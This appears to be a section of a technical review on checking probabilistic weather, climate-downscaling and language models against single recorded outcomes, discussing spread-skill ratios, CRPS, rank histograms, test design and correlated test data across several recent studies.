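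Recorded video contains only one future for each moment. To get more, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 127 scenes from real video in a 3D simulator for their Forking Paths data set. Annotators then steered a pedestrian towards different destinations, giving an average of 5.9 continuations per scene. One of the paper's scores measures the distance from each continuation to the nearest of 20 predicted paths. It tests whether a model covers the plausible paths, but not whether it gives them the right probabilities, because one accurate sample among the 20 is enough for a good score on a continuation.

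Human answers to the same input don't always vary in the way the model should learn. Forking Paths reflects the destinations its annotators were given, not how often real pedestrians go there. Two doctors' opinions of an X-ray count as two true outcomes if the model predicts doctors' opinions, but not if it predicts whether the bone will heal, because doctors can agree and be wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a health outcome happens only once per patient.

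### Contexts that recur in text

A context can recur naturally in text if it is short. Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026), in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, searched held-out web text for the tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared between given left and right neighbours. For example, "end", "rest" and "state" could all appear between "the" and "of". They kept contexts that occurred at least eight times and evaluated up to 8,192 of them. The median context occurred 22 times, with 12 different tokens in the gap.

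They used these counts to test a language model with 170 million parameters that learns to fill in masked tokens. One test checked whether the model preferred tokens that had occurred in a gap to equally common tokens that had not. Two others looked only at tokens that had occurred, and checked whether the model ranked them by frequency:

| Test | Start of training | Peak | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
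| Prefers a token that occurred to one that did not | 62.4% | 87.3% | 50% |
| Prefers the more frequent of two that occurred | 69.5% | 75.6% | 50% |
| Ranks the most frequent token first | 36.2% | 46.4% | 11.5% |

The first test reached 90% of its total improvement after about 116 million training tokens, and the second and third did so after 247 and 234 million. So the model learned which outcomes were possible before it learned how probable they were. The gap depended on the training schedule. When the learning rate increased gradually, the first and third tests reached that point almost together, at 187 and 192 million tokens.

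Held-out counts are noisy. If two tokens have true probabilities of 20% and 15%, counts from 22 occurrences of a context give the wrong order more than a quarter of the time, so even a perfect model would fail some comparisons. To check the method, Müller and colleagues repeated it on a random walk over 32 symbols, where each step stays at the same symbol or moves up or down by one, with known probabilities. Tests based on counts and tests based on exact probabilities agreed on which symbols were possible. On the frequency ranking, their accuracies differed by about 2 percentage points on average.

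These tests compare rankings, so a model can pass them with probabilities that are too extreme or too even. They also apply only to contexts of two tokens. A prompt of several hundred words rarely recurs, and p(y|x) for the full prompt can differ greatly from the average over all texts that share its last few words.

### Many inputs or many repeats

An evaluator who can collect 10,000 outcomes could spread them over 5,000 inputs or concentrate them on a few. Ahdritz and colleagues leave the general trade-off open, but it can be calculated for one simple target, the average squared error of the model's mean.

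With k outcomes at an input, the evaluator averages (yᵢ − m)(yⱼ − m) over all pairs. Let B be the average squared error over inputs and τ² the variance of the squared error between inputs. For N outcomes in total, each with noise variance σ², the variance of the final estimate is

[ kτ² + 4Bσ² + 2σ⁴/(k − 1) ] / N.

The first term favours more inputs and the last favours more repeats. In the table, σ = 1 and the errors in the mean are normally distributed, with a typical size of 0.3 for the good model and 1 for the bad one, so their average squared errors are 0.09 and 1.

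| Design | Standard error, good model | Standard error, bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 inputs, 2 outcomes each | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 inputs, 10 outcomes each | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 100 inputs, 100 outcomes each | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 10 inputs, 1,000 outcomes each | 0.041 | 0.45 |

Two true outcomes per input are best for the bad model, because its error varies so much between inputs. For the good model, noise in the outcomes matters more, and about ten outcomes per input are better than two. Ten inputs are too few in both cases.

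With a thousand repeats at one input, the evaluator can see the shape of p(y|x), including a second peak or a moderately rare extreme, and can estimate the standard deviation of a normal distribution to within about 2%. A pair of outcomes cannot show any of this for an individual input. But if the model fails badly on one input in a hundred, a test on ten random inputs has a 90% chance of including none of the failures, whereas a test on 5,000 inputs will include about 50.

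## Weather and climate models checked against one record

Evaluators often apply several kinds of check to the same weather model, and the results do not always agree. Each forecast has only one true outcome, because the weather at a given time and place happens only once. Evaluators usually take that outcome from an analysis, which is a weather service's best estimate of the atmosphere's state, based on measurements and a short forecast. A reanalysis, such as ECMWF's ERA5, uses the same analysis system throughout several past decades.

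Many recent models do downscaling, adding fine detail to a coarse map. If the coarse map is a blurred reanalysis, the original sharp map is the true outcome. A climate model that runs freely for decades has no true outcome to compare against, because its weather on a given date is unrelated to the real weather on that date. *GCD* (2026), which downscales five global climate models, therefore compares only overall statistics such as the 99th percentile. A model that ignores its input could pass this comparison.

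### The spread–error check

Forecasters commonly check whether an ensemble's spread matches the size of its errors. At one input, suppose that the true outcome y and the m members are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². The ensemble mean x̄ then has variance σ²/m, so

E(y − x̄)² = σ² + σ²/m = (1 + 1/m) · σ².

The sample variance s² of the members, with divisor m − 1, has expected value σ². Averaging over inputs gives

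mean of (y − x̄)² = (1 + 1/m) · mean of s².

The spread–skill ratio is the square root of the ratio of the right-hand side to the left-hand side. It is 1 for a perfect model and below 1 if the ensemble has too little spread for its errors. Without the factor 1 + 1/m, a perfect ensemble of ten would have a ratio of 0.95.

The ratio compares averages over inputs, so a wrong model can also have a ratio of 1. In the N(x,1) example, the input-blind model's samples and the true outcomes both have a variance of 2 around zero. Too much spread can also hide a bias. If the truth is N(0,1) everywhere and the model predicts N(0.75, 1.25²), the mean squared error of its mean equals its variance, because 1 + 0.75² = 1.25².

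The noisiest cases dominate the averages. In the earlier example, the true standard deviation was 10 mm on half of the days and 1 mm on the other half. A large ensemble with half the correct spread on only the quiet days would still have a spread-to-error ratio of 0.996.

### Downscaling real weather

In *IPSL-AID*, Kingston, Boucher and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to sharpen ERA5 maps from cells about 250 km wide to about 25 km. They used data from 2015–2019 for training and 2021 for testing, with ten samples per input. The model did very well on pooled measures. Its power spectra closely followed the real ones, and its 99.5th-percentile rainfall rate was 2.45 mm per hour, compared with 2.43 in ERA5 and 2.15 for a network trained on squared error.

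The rank histograms were nearly flat for temperature and wind, with slight slopes, but the precipitation histogram had a spike at the lowest rank. Kingston and colleagues interpret this as overestimation and possibly too little spread. Another possible cause is that the network predicts traces of rain at dry points. If every member has 0.001 mm per hour where the true value is zero, the true value gets the lowest rank even though the CRPS is only 0.001 mm per hour. The histogram can therefore be skewed when the CRPS is low, and the average CRPS for precipitation was only 0.04 mm per hour, partly because most places are dry most of the time.

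The spread–skill ratios were slightly below 1 for all variables. However, the published formula computes the ensemble variance by dividing by the number of members, m, instead of m − 1, so a perfect ensemble of ten would score about 0.95. The published errors allow a rough correction, because the mean squared error of a single sample exceeds that of the ten-member mean by 0.9 times the model's variance. For temperature, the root-mean-square errors are 0.71 K for one sample and 0.52 K for the mean, which gives a corrected ratio of about 1.03. The same calculation gives 0.87 and 0.84 for the two wind components. These figures are approximate because the errors are rounded and may come from different sets of dates.

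Kingston's group also found that the spread was too small where errors were large. Some of this may be a selection effect. Large errors occur partly because the truth was unusual that day, so even a perfect ensemble has too little spread in the cases with the largest errors. Grouping cases by season or location avoids this.

In *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling*, Molinaro, Siegenheim and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to turn 25 km maps of Europe into 5 km maps. They then applied it to single forecasts from five weather models and compared the resulting 16-member ensembles with measurements from about 10,000 stations between July 2024 and June 2025. At short range, the CRPS was often 15–30% lower than that of the raw forecast. The error of the ensemble mean fell by at most about 14%.

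Much of the gain in CRPS could come simply from having an ensemble. In the N(x,1) example, replacing the single value x with the true distribution lowered the CRPS from 0.798 to 0.564. Adding random noise of the right size to a raw forecast with normal errors would lower the CRPS by the same 29%, or by 25% with 16 samples and the standard estimate, without adding real detail. The same network trained on squared error improved the CRPS only slightly, but it also returned a single value. A fairer comparison would add noise to that network's output as well.

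Molinaro, Siegenheim and colleagues left calibration checks for future work. They trained their model on pairs showing the same moment at two resolutions, so it learns how uncertain the fine detail is, but not how uncertain a forecast becomes after three days. Its ensembles are therefore likely to be too narrow at longer range.

*Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues at ECMWF, 2025) describes a model trained on 20 years of paired forecasts at 100 km and 30 km. The model downscaled an ensemble of ten forecasts from 100 km to 30 km. The downscaled ensemble had a better fair CRPS than the coarse one for near-surface temperature and wind, and its small-scale spectra matched those of the 30 km physical ensemble for most variables.

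A first version of this model produced realistic structures and had good scores but missed the lowest pressures and strongest winds in Hurricane Idalia. As with other rare extremes, the error had little effect on the average scores. Further training with much more noise brought the distribution of pressures close to that of the physical ensemble, although the model still slightly underestimated the peak winds.

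The final ensemble had more spread than the physical one. This does not show that its spread was too large, because the physical ensemble is also a forecast. Testing whether it was too large would require comparing it with the observed errors.

### Following the coarse map

Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, compared two ways of using the coarse map. One diffusion model received it during training. The other learned from fine maps alone and used the coarse map only during sampling, like the DPS method in the synthetic tests. They tested both with 16 samples per input, on coarse versions of real weather and on maps from LUCIE, a fast neural climate model. The spread–skill ratios were:

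| Model and input | Temperature | East–west wind | North–south wind | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, real weather | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Posterior sampling, real weather | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, LUCIE | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Posterior sampling, LUCIE | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Both models were overconfident everywhere. On real weather, posterior sampling had a slightly better ratio between spread and error for three of the four variables, but its CRPS was about twice as high for temperature and wind (1.10 K against 0.57 K for temperature). Its errors and spread were both larger, and the ratio depends only on their relative size.

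The LUCIE rows are harder to interpret because LUCIE runs freely for years, so its days do not correspond to real ones. The conditional model's CRPS for north–south wind was 0.47 m/s with LUCIE's maps and 1.55 m/s with real ones. A lower score with LUCIE's maps would be very surprising in a comparison of individual days, which suggests that these scores compare long-term averages. If so, a low ratio may mainly reflect a bias in LUCIE's climate.

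Guan and colleagues also averaged each fine map back to the coarse grid and compared the result with the input, a check that needs no true outcome. The conditional model's maps matched their inputs more closely than those from posterior sampling. With posterior sampling, the north–south wind looked much the same whether the input came from real weather or from LUCIE, although the two inputs differed. Yet posterior sampling matched the real spectra better at large scales. A model can match a spectrum, as it can pass other pooled comparisons, without fully using its input.

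This check works when the coarse map is an average of the fine one. It is less suitable for pairs of global and regional climate models, such as those of Schillinger and colleagues, because the regional model's large-scale average can differ from the global model's.

### Hours that do not add up

A downscaling model can be well calibrated for each hour but wrong for the whole day. *Beyond Resolution* (Glawion, Polz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a single diffusion model that generates hourly rain and temperature over Europe from a global simulation, with a regional simulation as the truth. The model also receives the previous hour's fine-resolution map with an adjustable amount of noise added. Each hour continues from the last when there is little noise, but at the maximum the model generates every hour separately.

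They tested both settings on July to December 2021, with 12 members:

| Check on rainfall | Hours generated separately | Each hour continues from the last |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the ensemble mean | 0.244 | 0.256 |
| Spread–skill ratio | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Hourly rank histogram | Closest to flat | Close to flat |
| Extremes in totals over 3 hours to 3 days | Up to twice too low | Mostly close, up to 22% too high for daily totals |

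Generating the hours separately scores better on the hourly checks, but generating them together is better for studying floods. When the model generates hours separately, heavy rain jumps from place to place between hours, so the daily total is spread too evenly. The rank histograms of the totals also become U-shaped and tilted.

Suppose hourly departures from the expected rainfall have a correlation of 0.8 from one hour to the next, 0.64 over two hours, and so on. Over 24 hours, the variance of their sum is about 176 times the hourly variance. If a model treats the hours as independent, the variance of the sum is only 24 times the hourly variance, so the standard deviation of the daily total is 63% too small. Checking each hour separately cannot detect this error, because each hour's distribution is unchanged.

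The connected setting also had a nearly flat hourly histogram despite its spread–skill ratio of 0.72. Dry weather may explain part of this. When the true rainfall and every ensemble member are zero, Glawion and colleagues choose the rank at random, so these cases add equally to every bar. If dry cases made up 60% of the data, a bar that was 20% too high among the other cases would be only 8% too high overall. The spread–skill ratio, by contrast, depends mainly on heavy rain, where the errors are largest.

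### Global forecasts trained one location at a time

Google DeepMind's GenCast generates a global forecast as a sequence of whole maps, each conditioned on the previous two. Its diffusion objective trains it to model the joint distribution of each map. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, FGN, whose training objective scores each location separately. FGN generates two maps for every training case, and the loss at each location is the fair CRPS of the two values.

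As the example of two rain cells showed, this loss does not penalise wrong dependence between locations. FGN relies on how randomness enters the network to capture that dependence. Each six-hour step uses only 32 random numbers, which affect the whole globe, to produce a state of about 87 million values, so the network cannot give each cell its own independent noise. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS also trains on a form of the CRPS but uses noise that varies by location.

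Shared noise makes the cells vary together, but not necessarily in the right way. One random number could make two neighbouring cells both wetter, or one wetter and the other drier, and the CRPS at each cell would be the same either way. The network's structure and training data have to make the realistic pattern easier to learn.

For 2023, FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the targets, and its spread–skill ratios were close to 1. Both results concern single locations. Tropical cyclone tracks test joint structure better, because a track depends on the pattern of wind and pressure over many cells and on how that pattern moves between time steps. FGN's forecasts were significantly better than GenCast's for the average track and for the probability that a cyclone passes a given place. Alet and colleagues report that FGN also captured joint structure better in most of the other cases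 they examined.

These results show that FGN improves on GenCast, but they don't show that its joint distribution is correct. FGN uses only 32 random numbers per step, so its distribution for a single step can't be exactly correct if real weather varies in more than 32 independent ways. For example, if a network responded linearly to these numbers, the departures from average rainfall in any 33 regions would satisfy the same linear equation in every sample it produced. The restriction is weaker for longer forecasts, which use new random numbers at each step. FGN also combines four separately trained networks, which adds some variety.

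### Storms chosen because they happened

*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* examines two severe Swiss storms, from June 2018 and June 2021. The study downscales ECMWF forecasts made one, two and three weeks ahead, using either a diffusion model or WRF, a physical model. The results for the two 50-member ensembles, across both storms and all three lead times, were:

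| Check | Raw ensemble | Diffusion ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in CRPS | 13–21% | 13–23% |
| Skill in pooled Wasserstein distance | 19–49% | 23–66% |
| Spread–skill ratio | 0.31–0.45 | 0.44–0.66 |

Downscaling improved the pooled distribution and the spread in every case, but it hardly changed the CRPS. It added realistic detail without improving the forecast of where and when the rain would fall.

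A spread–skill ratio well below 1 is weak evidence of too little spread here, because the storms were chosen for the study because they were extreme. Suppose that outcomes follow N(0,1) and a large ensemble correctly predicts N(0,1) every time. If an evaluator tests it only on the highest 1% of outcomes, its spread–skill ratio is 0.37. Even a perfect forecast made weeks before a thunderstorm would probably be close to the usual summer distribution, and it would look overconfident in the same way.

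The skill in CRPS has a similar problem because the reference forecast is a single value, the average summer rainfall at each point. In the N(0,1) example, replacing the average with the full distribution lowers the CRPS on the highest 1% of outcomes by about 21%. An input-blind ensemble could therefore have much the same skill as the forecasts in the table, although the exact figure for rainfall would differ.

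WRF had almost perfect ratios for the 2018 storm at one and three weeks, 0.98 and 1.04. However, it was so slow that the study ran only three members, starting from the ECMWF forecasts with the least, the middle and the most rain over Switzerland. If rainfall totals were normally distributed, picking the lowest, middle and highest of 50 would more than double their spread compared with a random sample. The good ratios may partly reflect this choice. For the 2021 storm, the ratios were between 0.14 and 0.34.

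### Errors in the record

Independent errors in the recorded outcomes make a perfect ensemble look too narrow, as with the buoy measurements. Errors that the model and the record share make a flawed model look better than it is, because the check cannot detect them. If a reanalysis is always one degree too cold in a mountain valley, a model trained on it will learn the same error. This will not worsen the model's score against that reanalysis, but comparing the model with a thermometer in the valley would reveal the error.

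The choice of record can also affect a comparison between models. Alet's team note that the original evaluation of GenCast scored it against ERA5, but scored ECMWF's physical ensemble against the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. The evaluation thus tested each model against the record closest to its own starting data. When Alet's team tested both a fine-tuned GenCast and the physical ensemble against ECMWF's starting states for 2023, GenCast still did better.

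Station measurements are more independent of the models, but a station measures one point and a model usually predicts an average over a grid cell. Suppose an ensemble's distribution for a cell's average temperature is correct and has a standard deviation of 1.5 K, while the station differs from that average by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 1 K. The spread–skill ratio measured against the station is then 0.83. A forecast for the station needs a wider distribution, so the evaluator has to decide whether the outcome is the temperature at the point or the cell average.

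Radar has trouble measuring very light rain, so the Swiss study sets rain below 0.1 mm per hour to zero before calculating most scores. It doesn't do this for the spectra, because the cut-off could create artificial variations in them. The scores that use the cut-off don't measure whether a model gets drizzle right.

When the true outcomes come from a regional simulation, as in Glawion's study, they have no measurement error, but the check cannot detect the simulation's own errors. Checks against simulator reruns have the same limitation.

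### Correlated test days

Weather data sets contain far fewer independent cases than values, because neighbouring cells and successive hours are correlated. Glawion's six-month test covers 4,416 hours and 30,976 grid points, or about 137 million values. If these were all independent, chance would typically change each bar of a 13-rank histogram by about 0.03% of its height. If they were equivalent to only 400 independent cases, the typical change would be 17%.

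When two models' scores are compared over time, a common approximation treats the correlation between successive score differences as ρ, the correlation over two steps as ρ², and so on. The effective number of cases is then about

n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

FGN's test year has four forecasts a day, or 1,460 in total. If ρ were 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 77 independent forecasts, and the true standard error would be more than four times the one calculated by assuming independence. FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, but these successes are not independent either, because temperatures at neighbouring heights and lead times come from the same forecasts.

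Other tests are much smaller. Dumont Le Brazidec's station scores come from 25 days in February 2024, and the Swiss study covers two storms, each with eight six-hour periods. Thousands of grid points do not make up for this, because a single weather pattern affects most of them at once.

Evaluators can allow for correlation by resampling blocks of consecutive days, much as Marzban and colleagues resampled whole seasons. Each block has to last longer than the weather patterns do. Even then, resampling one year cannot show how well the model would perform in a year with different weather. Testing that requires more years of data, which the evaluator has to keep out of the training set.
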